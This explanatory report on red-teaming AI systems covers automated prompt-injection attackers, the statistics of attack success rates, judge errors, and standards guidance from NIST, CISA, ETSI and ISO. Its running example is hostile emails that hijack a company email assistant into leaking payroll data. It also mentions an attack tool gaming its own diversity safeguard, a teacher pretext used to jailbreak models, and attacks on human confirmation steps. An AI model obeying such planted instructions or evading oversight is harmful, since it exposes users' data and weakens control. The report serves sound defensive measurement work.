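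There is better evidence that the tools were repeating themselves. He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack, then checked every 25 training steps how well the strategies found so far explained a separate set of attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and PISmith's stagnated or declined from early in training. Both tools had safeguards against repetition, but these measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied its safeguard by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

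OpenAI had the same problem when it trained its attacker against a single defender. The attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses helped, because no single attack worked on all of them.

PIPETTE, a system built by He and colleagues, directly rewards new strategies. A successful attack earns an extra reward of 1 − E, where E is how fully the known strategies explain it. A reworded version of a known strategy with E = 0.95 earns 0.05, while a mostly new strategy with E = 0.2 earns 0.8. Against models trained on the resulting attacks, attackers succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks, even when they revised their text about 250 times. PIPETTE also retrains the defender in a different way, so the greater variety of attacks may not fully explain this result.

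Retraining can also make an agent safer only by making it worse at ordinary tasks. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B completed only 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. By contrast, Qwen3-4B completed 65% after PIPETTE, up slightly from 62%. A test that measures only attacks would not show this difference.

Red teams should group successful attacks by strategy before counting them. If 3,000 hostile emails all claim that the user's task is finished, the team has one finding with 3,000 examples. Competition counts need the same caution. Gray Swan's organisers removed exact copies but still counted an attack with one changed word as new.

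### How later models have fared

Models have become much harder to hijack since CAISI's tests. In 2026, OpenAI ran the human attacks from the Gray Swan competition on GPT-5.6, and the model resisted them all. The judge recorded one success, but a person who checked it found that the judge was wrong.

GPT-Red still succeeded just under 4% of the time when it wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario. GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on sets of especially strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training. Wallace and colleagues tested the model without the other defences a real product would have, so an attacker would probably do worse in practice. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and an attacker who works differently might do better.

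Progress has also been uneven. CAISI found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek remained easier than leading American models to hijack into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details.

None of these rates can be compared with the 81% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to measure improvement, because the tasks and attackers were different. The gap CAISI found between old and new attacks remains, though it is much smaller. A company that tests a new model only with last year's attacks will probably find an attack success rate close to zero whether or not the model is safe.

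### From weeks to hours

Some companies now have an AI agent run the testing as well as write the attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, May 2026) claims that this cuts the work from weeks to hours. All three authors work at Dreadnode, and their agent runs on the company's toolkit, so they have a commercial interest in the claim.

The operator describes a goal in ordinary language. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, runs the attacks, scores the answers and drafts a report. The operator can ask it to try something else or to focus on attacks that partly worked. In a trial on Meta's Llama Scout model, the operator wrote no code and about 85% of attacks succeeded.

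The weeks in the claim are mainly time testers spend assembling attacks, transformations and scoring programs. An agent could plausibly do this in hours, since it is ordinary programming, which AI agents are good at. But the 85% figure measures how well the attacks worked on one model, not how much time anybody saved.

The trial also covered only part of a red-teaming exercise. The testers were trying to get forbidden answers from a model, which requires no mailbox, payroll manager or copy of a company's system. In a test of the email assistant, an agent could shorten the days spent writing and varying hostile emails. It would save much less of the time people spend agreeing on the rules, getting access and deciding how serious a leak would be. Faster testing also produces more results to check, so a team that saves two weeks of programming may need some of that time for review.

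### Which method suits which question

| Question | Best method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider get the payroll file out of this system? | Experts | Failure may reflect the experts' limits |
| How often does a known type of attack work, and do small changes matter? | Software with a reliable judge | Near-duplicates inflate the count |
| Has an update brought back an old weakness? | Software that replays stored attacks | It will not find a new kind of attack |
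| Which of several models resists hijacking best? | A competition, or the same adaptive software on each | The company's own filters and permissions are missing |
| What has nobody on the team thought of? | A competition or invited outsiders | Outsiders need a copy that is safe to attack |

The company with ten days to test its assistant should start with experts, because someone has to find the attack pathway and write a success condition that a program can check. Software can then vary the experts' best attack emails overnight, and the experts can spend the next morning on the attacks that use a new strategy or got unexpectedly far. This division of labour suits a small budget because the experts don't spend time on repetitive work.

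A public competition makes little sense for one company's internal assistant. The company would have to build a convincing copy and attract skilled outsiders to attack it, and could learn as much by hiring two or three of them. It can still use published competition results when it chooses a model. Developers of models with millions of users have a stronger case for running competitions, because their real attackers will be as numerous and varied as the contestants.

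## What attack success rates measure

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that meet the success condition. If 42 of 1,000 hostile emails cause the company assistant to reveal a salary, the rate is 4.2%.

However, teams calculate this rate in different ways. Suppose a team tries each of 100 harmful requests 50 times, and 210 of the 5,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is again 4.2%. But if 60 of the requests got at least one harmful answer, the team could also report a rate of 60%. Much of the research on jailbreaks reports the second kind of figure, also under the name "attack success rate".

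### When two rates are comparable

A measured attack success rate estimates the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds, which nobody can observe directly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, argue that two rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity under the same threat model, and only if each is a sound estimate of it. The threat model has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker has and in what proportions, and what access and resources the attacker has. The red team also has to fix how it combines several attempts at one goal. The paper finds invalid comparisons in well-known jailbreak studies, similar to comparing survival three years after one medical treatment with survival two years after another.

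One of these studies, by Huang and colleagues, reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one, both against Meta's Llama 2 13B. The established method adds a computed string of characters to a request, and the study collected one answer per request. The new method changes only the settings that control the model's randomness, but the study collected 392 answers per request and kept the one that looked most harmful. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. The gap in success rates therefore doesn't show which method is better.

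Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak. They sent it 160 prompts from another study unchanged, 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one answer as harmful. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Even so, a fair test of a new method that gets 50 tries per prompt would also give the unchanged prompts 50 tries.

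A success rate can be meaningless if the prompts don't ask for anything harmful. Some of the original study's 160 "harmful" prompts asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, or for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers these isn't breaking any reasonable rule, but the study counted the answers as successful attacks. It also reported a success rate of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts in that category with OpenAI's policy and concluded that one clearly asked for a violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

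Comparing categories within one test has a similar problem. If the prompts about crime are harder to get past a model than the prompts about adult content, a lower attack success rate for crime may reflect only that difference.

Changing the judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. In one set of results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With a judge based on ChatGPT, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

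Applied strictly, the argument rules out most comparisons between rates from different publications, though rankings may still be comparable because some differences in method shift all the rates in the same direction. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge called it harmful ten times out of ten. Across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, the rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The rate for one attack, PAIR, fell from 96% to 80%, but the attacks stayed in the same order.

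The drop came entirely from randomness in the judge. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same answer, judging each answer ten times gave the same success rate as judging it once. This setting makes a result easier to repeat, but the judge's verdicts can still be consistently wrong.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who makes k independent attempts, each with success probability p, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the invented email assistant, where p was 0.042, 50 emails give about an 88% chance of at least one leak.

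The formula is valid only if every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often not the case. Suppose a criminal attacks many companies that use similar assistants, and the average success rate is 4.2%. This could mean that every company leaks on 4.2% of emails, or that 4.2% of companies have a badly set permission and leak every time, while the others never do. In the second case, sending more emails to the same company does not raise the chance of a leak.

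| How the 4.2% arises | Companies that leak after 1 email | After 10 emails | After 50 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company leaks on 4.2% of emails | 4.2% | 35% | 88% |
| One company in ten leaks on 42% of emails, the rest never | 4.2% | 10% | 10% |
| 4.2% of companies always leak, the rest never | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

A team that measures only the average can't tell these cases apart. It has to try each target several times and record each target's results separately. It also has to do this for each wording it sends to a single company. If a filter always blocks a certain email, sending 50 copies is no better than sending one.

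Putting the average into the formula overstates the risk whenever the chances differ between goals. Applying the formula to each goal separately and averaging the results avoids this error, but understates the risk after a small test. Suppose a harmful request gets through once in 500 tries on average. There is an 82% chance that it will never succeed in a test of 100 tries, in which case the team will record its probability as zero, even though an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has an 86% chance of getting through at least once.

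Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured the size of this error. They made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and predicted how many requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Predictions calculated separately for each request missed the true figure by an average of 12 percentage points. For an attack on GPT-4.1 mini that randomly changes letters in the request, the predicted success rate was 77% of requests and the true figure was 93%.

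Their own method estimates how the chances vary across requests, using a family of curves called beta distributions. If S is the share of requests that succeed within n attempts, the predicted share for a larger number N is

1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α,

where α comes from the fitted curve. A larger α means that the remaining requests give way sooner. For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 84%. The average error fell to less than two points. The fitted curve applies only to that attacker, model, judge and set of requests, so a company can't borrow α from somebody else's test.

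More attempts can also change which attack looks best. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the letter-changing attack did worse on the first try than an attack that adds text written by a specially trained model, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A team should therefore compare attacks at the number of attempts its threat model allows.

### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose the team sends 300 hostile emails and none of them causes a leak. The true rate may still be above zero. If it were u, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − u)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

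u = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The team can therefore give 1% as a 95% upper bound. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of attempts.

Even if the true rate is at the 1% bound, an attacker who sends another 300 emails has a 95% chance of at least one success. For that chance to be below 5%, the true rate would have to be under about 0.02%. Showing that the rate is this low would take more than 17,000 attempts without a success.

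The attempts must also be independent. If the team wrote 30 emails and sent each one ten times, it has tried only 30 wordings. If each wording either always works or never does, the upper bound on the share of wordings that work is about 10%.

Most importantly, the bound covers only emails drawn from the same distribution as the 300, meaning the same kinds of attack in the same proportions. It doesn't limit the success rate of an attack the team did not think of. In CAISI's hijacking tests, running the old attacks more times would not have shown how well the new ones worked. The bound also doesn't apply directly when software revises each attack in response to the last one, because the attempts are then neither independent nor all of the same kind.

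### When the judge is wrong

So far, the calculations have assumed that the team knows which attempts succeeded. A judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-positive rate is the share of failures that it counts as successes. If the true success rate is θ, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = sensitivity × θ + false-positive rate × (1 − θ).

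If the true rate is 2%, the sensitivity 90% and the false-positive rate 3%, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.0474, or about 4.7%. This is more than twice the true rate because failures outnumber successes by 49 to one.

A team that knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.9 − 0.03) = 0.02. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which comes from medical screening, and shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the judge in this example, false positives and misses cancel out at a true rate of about 23%.

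The same bias can understate the effect of a repair. In the email example, asking employees to confirm each message cut the leak rate from 4.2% to 0.6%. If the team had relied on this judge instead of checking the outside mailbox, it would have measured 6.7% before and 3.5% after, and a repair that stopped six out of seven leaks would have seemed to stop only about half.

#### How well the team knows the error rates

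A team estimates a judge's error rates by having people check a sample of its verdicts. If they check 100 failed attempts and find that the judge counted three as successes, the estimated error rate for failed attempts is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 8.5%. If the error rate were 1%, the corrected success rate in the example would be about 4.2%. If it were above 4.7%, the correction would give a negative number, which the team would have to report as zero. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty from the human-checked sample in their confidence intervals. When real successes are rare, the team should spend most of its checking time on failures, or have a person check every attempt that the judge counts as a success.

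#### Error rates that change between tests

The correction also fails if the error rates were measured on a different system or attack. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, so the measured success rates are 60% for one and 46% for the other.

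In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) tested nine models with 25 scenarios in which the attacker pretends to want to prevent a crime. In one scenario, the attacker poses as a teacher who worries that students are making a fake passport and asks what their plan might look like. The researchers ran one version with fixed attacker messages and another in which a language model adapted the messages to the target's replies. A small language model judged the results, and the researchers then checked all 225 conversations in each version by hand.

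| Version | Successes according to the judge | Successes according to people | Failures the judge counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | 60 of 225 (27%) | 19 of 225 (8%) | 44 of 206 (21%) |
| Adapted messages | 113 of 225 (50%) | 108 of 225 (48%) | 12 of 117 (10%) |

Adapting the messages less than doubled the success rate when the judge scored the results, but raised it almost sixfold when people did. Using the judge's error rates on the adapted messages to correct its figure for the fixed messages would give about 20%, still more than twice the rate people found.

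Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using the same judge error rates for different models can make the worse model look better. In one comparison of two models' answers to biology questions, the confidence interval clearly favored the worse model. Fiedler studied ordinary exam questions, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks. A wrong estimate of the judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate distorts the result more when the two rates are closer together.

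#### False positives over many attempts

Judge errors distort attack success rates most when a goal counts as achieved if any one attempt succeeds. Suppose a system never gives a harmful answer, and the judge has a false-positive rate of 3%. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it reports at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%, so the system would appear to fail on most goals.

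*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds signs of this in real attacks. The study collected 6,642 human labels for answers that models gave under attack. Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 variations of each request, appeared to be the strongest attack in one comparison but was the weakest after a correction for false positives. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes all agreed on the wrong verdict.

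The title refers to the finding that judges did only slightly better than chance on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. They would probably do better in an ordinary test. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, so the set left out most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise.

### Scale's test of cyber misuse

Even a perfect judge would need a definition of harm, and harm is especially hard to define in cyber security. A port scanner, which finds the points on a network that accept connections, is useful to both defenders and attackers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI handles this by scoring the request and the response separately.

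Graders score the user's request before they read the answer, so that the answer doesn't affect how malicious the request seems. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. A user who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has to find a target. The two scores together determine the severity. For example, a working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim.

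In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each test consisted of one message and one answer, and a language model judged whether the answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model did worst, with violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best were under 1% (at most 18 violations each).

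The gap between 44% and less than 1% is probably too large for judge error to explain. A difference of half a percentage point between the two best models would mean little, since it could come from about nine verdicts. The percentages also combine medium and critical violations, so they don't show which model gives the most dangerous help. And they apply to single answers, although Scale recommends testing models as agents that write and run code, because attackers use them that way.

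Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and public bodies, so it benefits when readers conclude that they need such testing. That is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the test, but it gives Scale no obvious reason to favour any of the six models.

Scale calls its score for the answer "capability uplift". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar term for something narrower, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A model that writes a working scanner gives a lot of help by Scale's measure, but it may give very little by the narrower one if the user could download an equally good scanner for free. Measuring the narrower kind requires comparing people who have the model with people who have only conventional tools.

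Scoring the request separately also shows when a model refuses too much. Scale writes four requests on a topic, ranging from harmless to clearly malicious, and checks whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless to defenders, who, according to Scale, are most of the people asking for such help. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

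### Why neither many findings nor none settles safety

A long list of findings may mean that a system is weak, but it may also mean that the team had more time than usual, counted slight variations of one attack separately, or set an easy success condition. Even a reliable rate doesn't show how much harm a success would do. An assistant that drafts a rude email in 30% of attempts may be safer than one that sends out the payroll file in 0.1% of attempts.

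The success rate in a test is not the probability of an incident, because testers choose attacks to learn about the system, while a criminal will repeat whichever attack works best. If one of the 100 kinds of email a team tries works every time and the others never work, the average success rate is 1%, but it is 100% for an attacker who finds that email.

A single confirmed success shows that a pathway exists. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red-teaming and criticize only turning the results into rates and comparing them. For the company assistant, one leaked salary is enough reason to fix the permissions, whatever the rate. But no number of failed attacks can show that every pathway is closed.

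A clean result still puts an upper limit on how often the tested attacks probably work. If skilled people searched hard with good access, it also makes an easy attack less likely to exist. How much less likely depends on how good the searchers are, which readers can't judge from the result alone. One way to measure this is to plant a few known weaknesses in a copy of the system and see how many the team finds. If the team misses half of them, finding nothing in the real system is weak evidence that no easy attack exists.

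### What a report must state

An attack success rate is usable only if readers can tell what it estimates. A report on the invented email assistant might include the following.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker and access | An outsider who can only send email |
| Attacks | 500 different emails, all written before the test |
| Counting rule | One attempt per email, with each attempt counted |
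| Success condition | The invented salary arrives in the team's outside mailbox |
| Judge | A program that checks the mailbox, with every success confirmed by a tester |
| System | The staging copy with all filters on and no confirmation step |
| Result | 21 leaks from 500 emails, or 4.2% (95% interval 2.8% to 6.3%) |

The 95% interval, which assumes independent attempts, matters most in small tests. In the trial by Lempinen and colleagues, the judge counted two successes in 25 attempts against one model and three in 25 against another. The intervals were 2% to 25% and 4% to 30%, so the test could not show which model was safer.

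If a language model judges whether attacks succeed, the report should also give the judge's error rates for each system and attack method, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. Monteuuis and colleagues recommend also reporting the judge's temperature and how many harmful verdicts count as a success. They advise averaging at least three runs of any attack that involves chance, because one of their test sets had only ten prompts, so a single changed result moved the success rate by ten percentage points.

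If the team records every attempt, others can recalculate the rate for one attempt or for 50, or apply a stricter success condition. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the available logs were not enough to reanalyse the old ones.

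## Voluntary guidance and technical standards

Guidance on red-teaming AI systems is spread across voluntary documents from government agencies, standards bodies and industry groups, and there is no single specification. Most of these documents are much clearer about the need for testing than about how to do it. A team can judge how useful a document is by checking whether it specifies who should test, which attackers to assume, when to repeat the test, and what to report.

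The team also needs to check whether the document covers attacks on the AI system or harmful uses of the model's capabilities. An outsider who makes the company's email assistant leak the payroll file is attacking the system, while an employee who asks the same assistant for help breaking into another company is misusing the model's capabilities. People call tests for both dangers red-teaming, and some official guidance puts them under one heading. However, a test for one is poor evidence about the other, because a model may obey or ignore a hostile email whether or not it can write working malware.

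### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

In January 2023, NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI risks across a whole organisation. The framework has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Testing falls under Measure, which calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. It also calls for the organisation to evaluate and document the system's security and resilience. The framework leaves the choice of attackers and attacks to the organisation, so a company could follow it with either a ten-day exercise on its email assistant or an afternoon of entering offensive requests into the chat window.

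On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment under a new name, the SI Risk Management Framework. SI stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in titles instead of AI. The draft's graphic still shows the same four functions. Only version 1.0 is finished, so a company that cites "the NIST framework" should state which version it followed.

The generative AI profile, AI 600-1, is more useful to a red team. It covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, from help with weapons to leaks of personal data, and suggests actions against each. NIST published it in July 2024 as a companion to the framework, in response to President Biden's 2023 executive order. The profile was not withdrawn when the order was revoked in January 2025.

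NIST describes red-teaming by experts, by members of the public, by a mix of the two, and by people working with an AI model. Large groups of ordinary users bring experiences that specialists lack. Experts can check or improve what the public writes, which helps when there are too few experts to do all the work. NIST also advises organisations to verify that the people who run these exercises are not developing the model being tested.

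The profile lists attacks but does not include attacker profiles. The attacks include direct and indirect prompt injection, data poisoning, attempts to copy a model by querying it, and attempts to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. A team with an email assistant would find its most important pathway on the list, but no method for deciding whether to spend four days or half a day testing it.

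NIST suggests regular adversarial testing but does not specify how often. It also advises organisations to analyse red-team results further before basing decisions on them. This is sensible because a faulty judge can easily double the measured success rate. However, NIST does not specify what a red-team report should contain.

AI 600-1 groups attacks on a system with abuse of a model. One suggested action covers testing resilience both to prompt injection and to the use of the model to write malicious code or phishing messages, and both fall under the risk that NIST calls information security. If a supplier states that it "red-teamed for information security in line with AI 600-1", a customer can't tell whether the testing included attempts to hijack the product.

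### CISA's case for treating AI as software

CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, published a short paper in November 2024 titled *AI Red Teaming: Applying Software TEVV for AI Evaluations*. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, validation and verification. CISA defines AI red-teaming as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. It treats red-teaming as part of AI testing, and AI testing as part of software testing.

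CISA argues that AI evaluators should build on the decades of work software testers have done on similar problems. One of its examples is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine whose software faults gave patients massive overdoses. Testers developed methods for dealing with potentially fatal software faults long before chatbots became a concern.

Much of this applies to the email assistant. Engineers already know how to keep a faithful test copy, freeze the version under test, track a defect until somebody repairs it and rerun old tests after every change. The analogy is weaker when a tester has to decide what to try. No specification lists the sentences that might cause a model to send out a payroll file, and a single pass or fail is weak evidence when the model's output varies.

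On the question of who should test, CISA's definition is so strict that the work of Microsoft's in-house red team would not count as red-teaming. For the other three questions, CISA in effect refers the reader to existing practice in software testing. That helps an experienced test manager, but probably not a small company with its first AI assistant.

### Tests of what a model enables

#### The White House's unpublished framework

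The American government's testing plan covers only what a model enables. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The benchmarking process would assess how good AI models are at advanced hacking and include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

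Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order places the 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. News reports usually describe this less precisely, as access for 30 days before release.

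The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time, but it decided not to publish it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and that the framework is not classified, although the benchmarks and the threshold are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that companies not invited to the meetings knew nothing about the contents. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

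The four questions have only partial answers. Federal agencies assess the models, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. The agencies share results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The public does not know which attackers the benchmark is designed around, or whether the agencies test a model again after an update.

The case for keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable. If the tasks were public, developers could train a model to do badly on them, and foreign governments would learn which hacking abilities worry the United States. The case for keeping the framework secret is much weaker, since it deals with confidentiality, access and procedure.

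The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch an error. The Federation proposes that research centres with long-standing government funding, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for funding. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because none are public.

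An outside assessor could check the benchmark without making it public, which answers the main argument for secrecy. The centres would not be fully independent, though, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to resist pressure from a developer but would find it harder to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong.

None of this would help the company with the email assistant, even if the White House published all of it. The benchmark measures whether a model can attack other people's computers, but the company needs to know whether its own assistant is vulnerable to attack. The two subjects overlap only in the threat model, which counts AI tools among an attacker's resources.

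#### The draft on measuring uplift

NIST's AI centre, now called CAISSI, is working on the same aspect of the subject and published an initial draft for comment on 24 November 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft as Special Publication 2400-801. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, and the final text may differ, so nobody can yet claim to have followed an agreed NIST method.

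Uplift in the narrow sense is a difference between two success rates:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with ordinary tools only).

Suppose 50 volunteers attempt a hacking exercise with a model's help and another 50 attempt it with a search engine and standard software. If 20 of the first group and 12 of the second succeed, the uplift is 0.40 − 0.24, or 16 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 34 points, so the model may not have helped.

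In a study like this, the choice of volunteers takes the place of a threat model, because there is no attacker trying to defeat the model's defences. Beginners may gain a great deal from a model that teaches experts nothing, and an average over both groups would describe neither. A hijacking test on the email assistant, by contrast, needs no comparison group, because the result is whether the payroll file reaches the outside mailbox.

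### ETSI's baseline for deployed systems

In late 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published EN 304 223, a cyber security standard for AI models and systems in use. According to *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026), the standard closely follows a voluntary British code of practice from January 2025 and covers the whole life of a system, from design to retirement.

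A company that wants to claim conformity with the standard has to do everything marked "shall", while "should" marks a recommendation. The standard does not oblige anybody to claim conformity, but Woolslayer expects auditors and buyers to start relying on it anyway. National bodies across the EU were due to adopt it by late 2026.

ETSI requires developers to test a system's security before releasing it, and expects the organisation that operates the system to test it again before deployment. A company that rents a model and builds an assistant around it therefore can't rely on the provider's test of the model and has to run its own. ETSI encourages developers and operators to use independent testers with relevant skills, but does not require it.

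ETSI treats a major update as a new release, so testing starts over, and it requires organisations to re-evaluate the models they use. The hard part is deciding what counts as major. Woolslayer suggests setting triggers in advance: a new model version, a new tool or connector, a large change to the safeguards, or a new task for an agent. These are better than a fixed date. Suppose a company's assistant could at first only read email, and an update lets it send email too. The model is unchanged, but the assistant could now send the payroll file outside the company.

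ETSI is less specific about attackers. It requires tests to cover misuse, manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information from the model's answers. The British code also requires developers and operators to analyse the threats to their system, including attacks specific to AI such as data poisoning. Teams must therefore have a threat model, which NIST's framework does not require, but the code does not explain how to build one.

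This standard's reporting provisions mostly concern flaws that outsiders find. Organisations must publish a policy that explains how researchers can report a vulnerability and what will happen to the report. Developers are expected to issue fixes where they can, notify operators, and plan for flaws that are difficult to repair, a provision that suits prompt injection because no patch removes it.

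Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells red-teaming and runs disclosure programmes, and the article ends by offering both. This commercial interest probably explains the article's emphasis. However, the summary clearly separates the standard's requirements from its recommendations, which is the distinction buyers most need.

### What ISO and the IEC have finished

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are writing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. They published the overview, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, in November 2025. It takes the approach CISA recommends and applies an existing series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI.

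A team first identifies the risks of the AI system and of its development and maintenance, then uses them to select suitable kinds of test. Some are familiar to software testers, while others are specific to AI, such as checks on the quality of training data and tests of the model itself. An annex gives an example of a risk assessment. The document is 34 pages long, but it incorporates requirements from two other standards in the 29119 series, on test processes and test documentation, so a company needs those as well.

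None of the clauses in part 2 is about red-teaming. For the email assistant, a team using part 2 would list "confidential data leaves the company" as a risk, rate it highly and plan a test of the complete system. This is a good start because it would stop the team from testing only the model. But an error could cause the same leak as easily as an attacker could, and whether anyone considers an attack through a stranger's email depends on who is on the team.

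ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is meant to fill that gap. Its scope covers identifying risks, objectives and attack vectors; planning and carrying out the assessment; reporting the findings; and fitting red-teaming into the life cycle of a system. ISO registered the project at stage 20.00 on 15 April 2025, and it was still at that stage in March 2026. Drafting and voting come between that stage and publication, which is stage 60.60.

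ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* was at the same stage in June 2026, although a working group had prepared a draft. It covers text-to-text generative systems and treats red-teaming as one method of assessing their quality, including safety. It builds on part 7, so a delay to one may delay the other.

The introduction to part 2 describes both parts in the present tense, as if they were already published. A company has reason to be suspicious of a supplier that advertises red-teaming "to ISO/IEC 42119-7", because the supplier can at best have been following a draft.

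Part 7 may offer little help with choosing attack pathways, even when it is finished. ISO wants technology-agnostic guidance that applies to every type of AI system, from a chatbot to a program that reads X-rays. Advice this general can cover how to define an attacker and document a finding, but it can hardly cover a pathway as specific as a hostile email that sits unread in a mailbox until an innocent question brings it into the model's input.

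### Industry guides to attacking agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and OWASP's AI Exchange project published a guide to red-teaming AI agents, with Huang (2025) as lead author. The guide sorts attacks on agents into twelve categories and provides procedures that testers can use to design their own test cases.

Several categories fit the email assistant. One covers the manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions, which is what a hostile email attempts. Another, which Huang calls "checker-out-of-the-loop", covers failures in which the person or program that should supervise an agent doesn't get the chance to step in. A team could use it to attack the step where an employee confirms each outgoing message. Other categories cover corruption of an agent's memory, damage that spreads from one compromised agent to connected systems, and actions that nobody can trace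 afterwards. The team can skip the category on exploiting several agents that work together, since it doesn't apply to a single assistant.

The guide is for experienced security testers. Huang assumes that they form an expert unit drawn from inside the organisation, outside it or both. Testing should start early and continue before and after deployment. It produces a set of technical findings.

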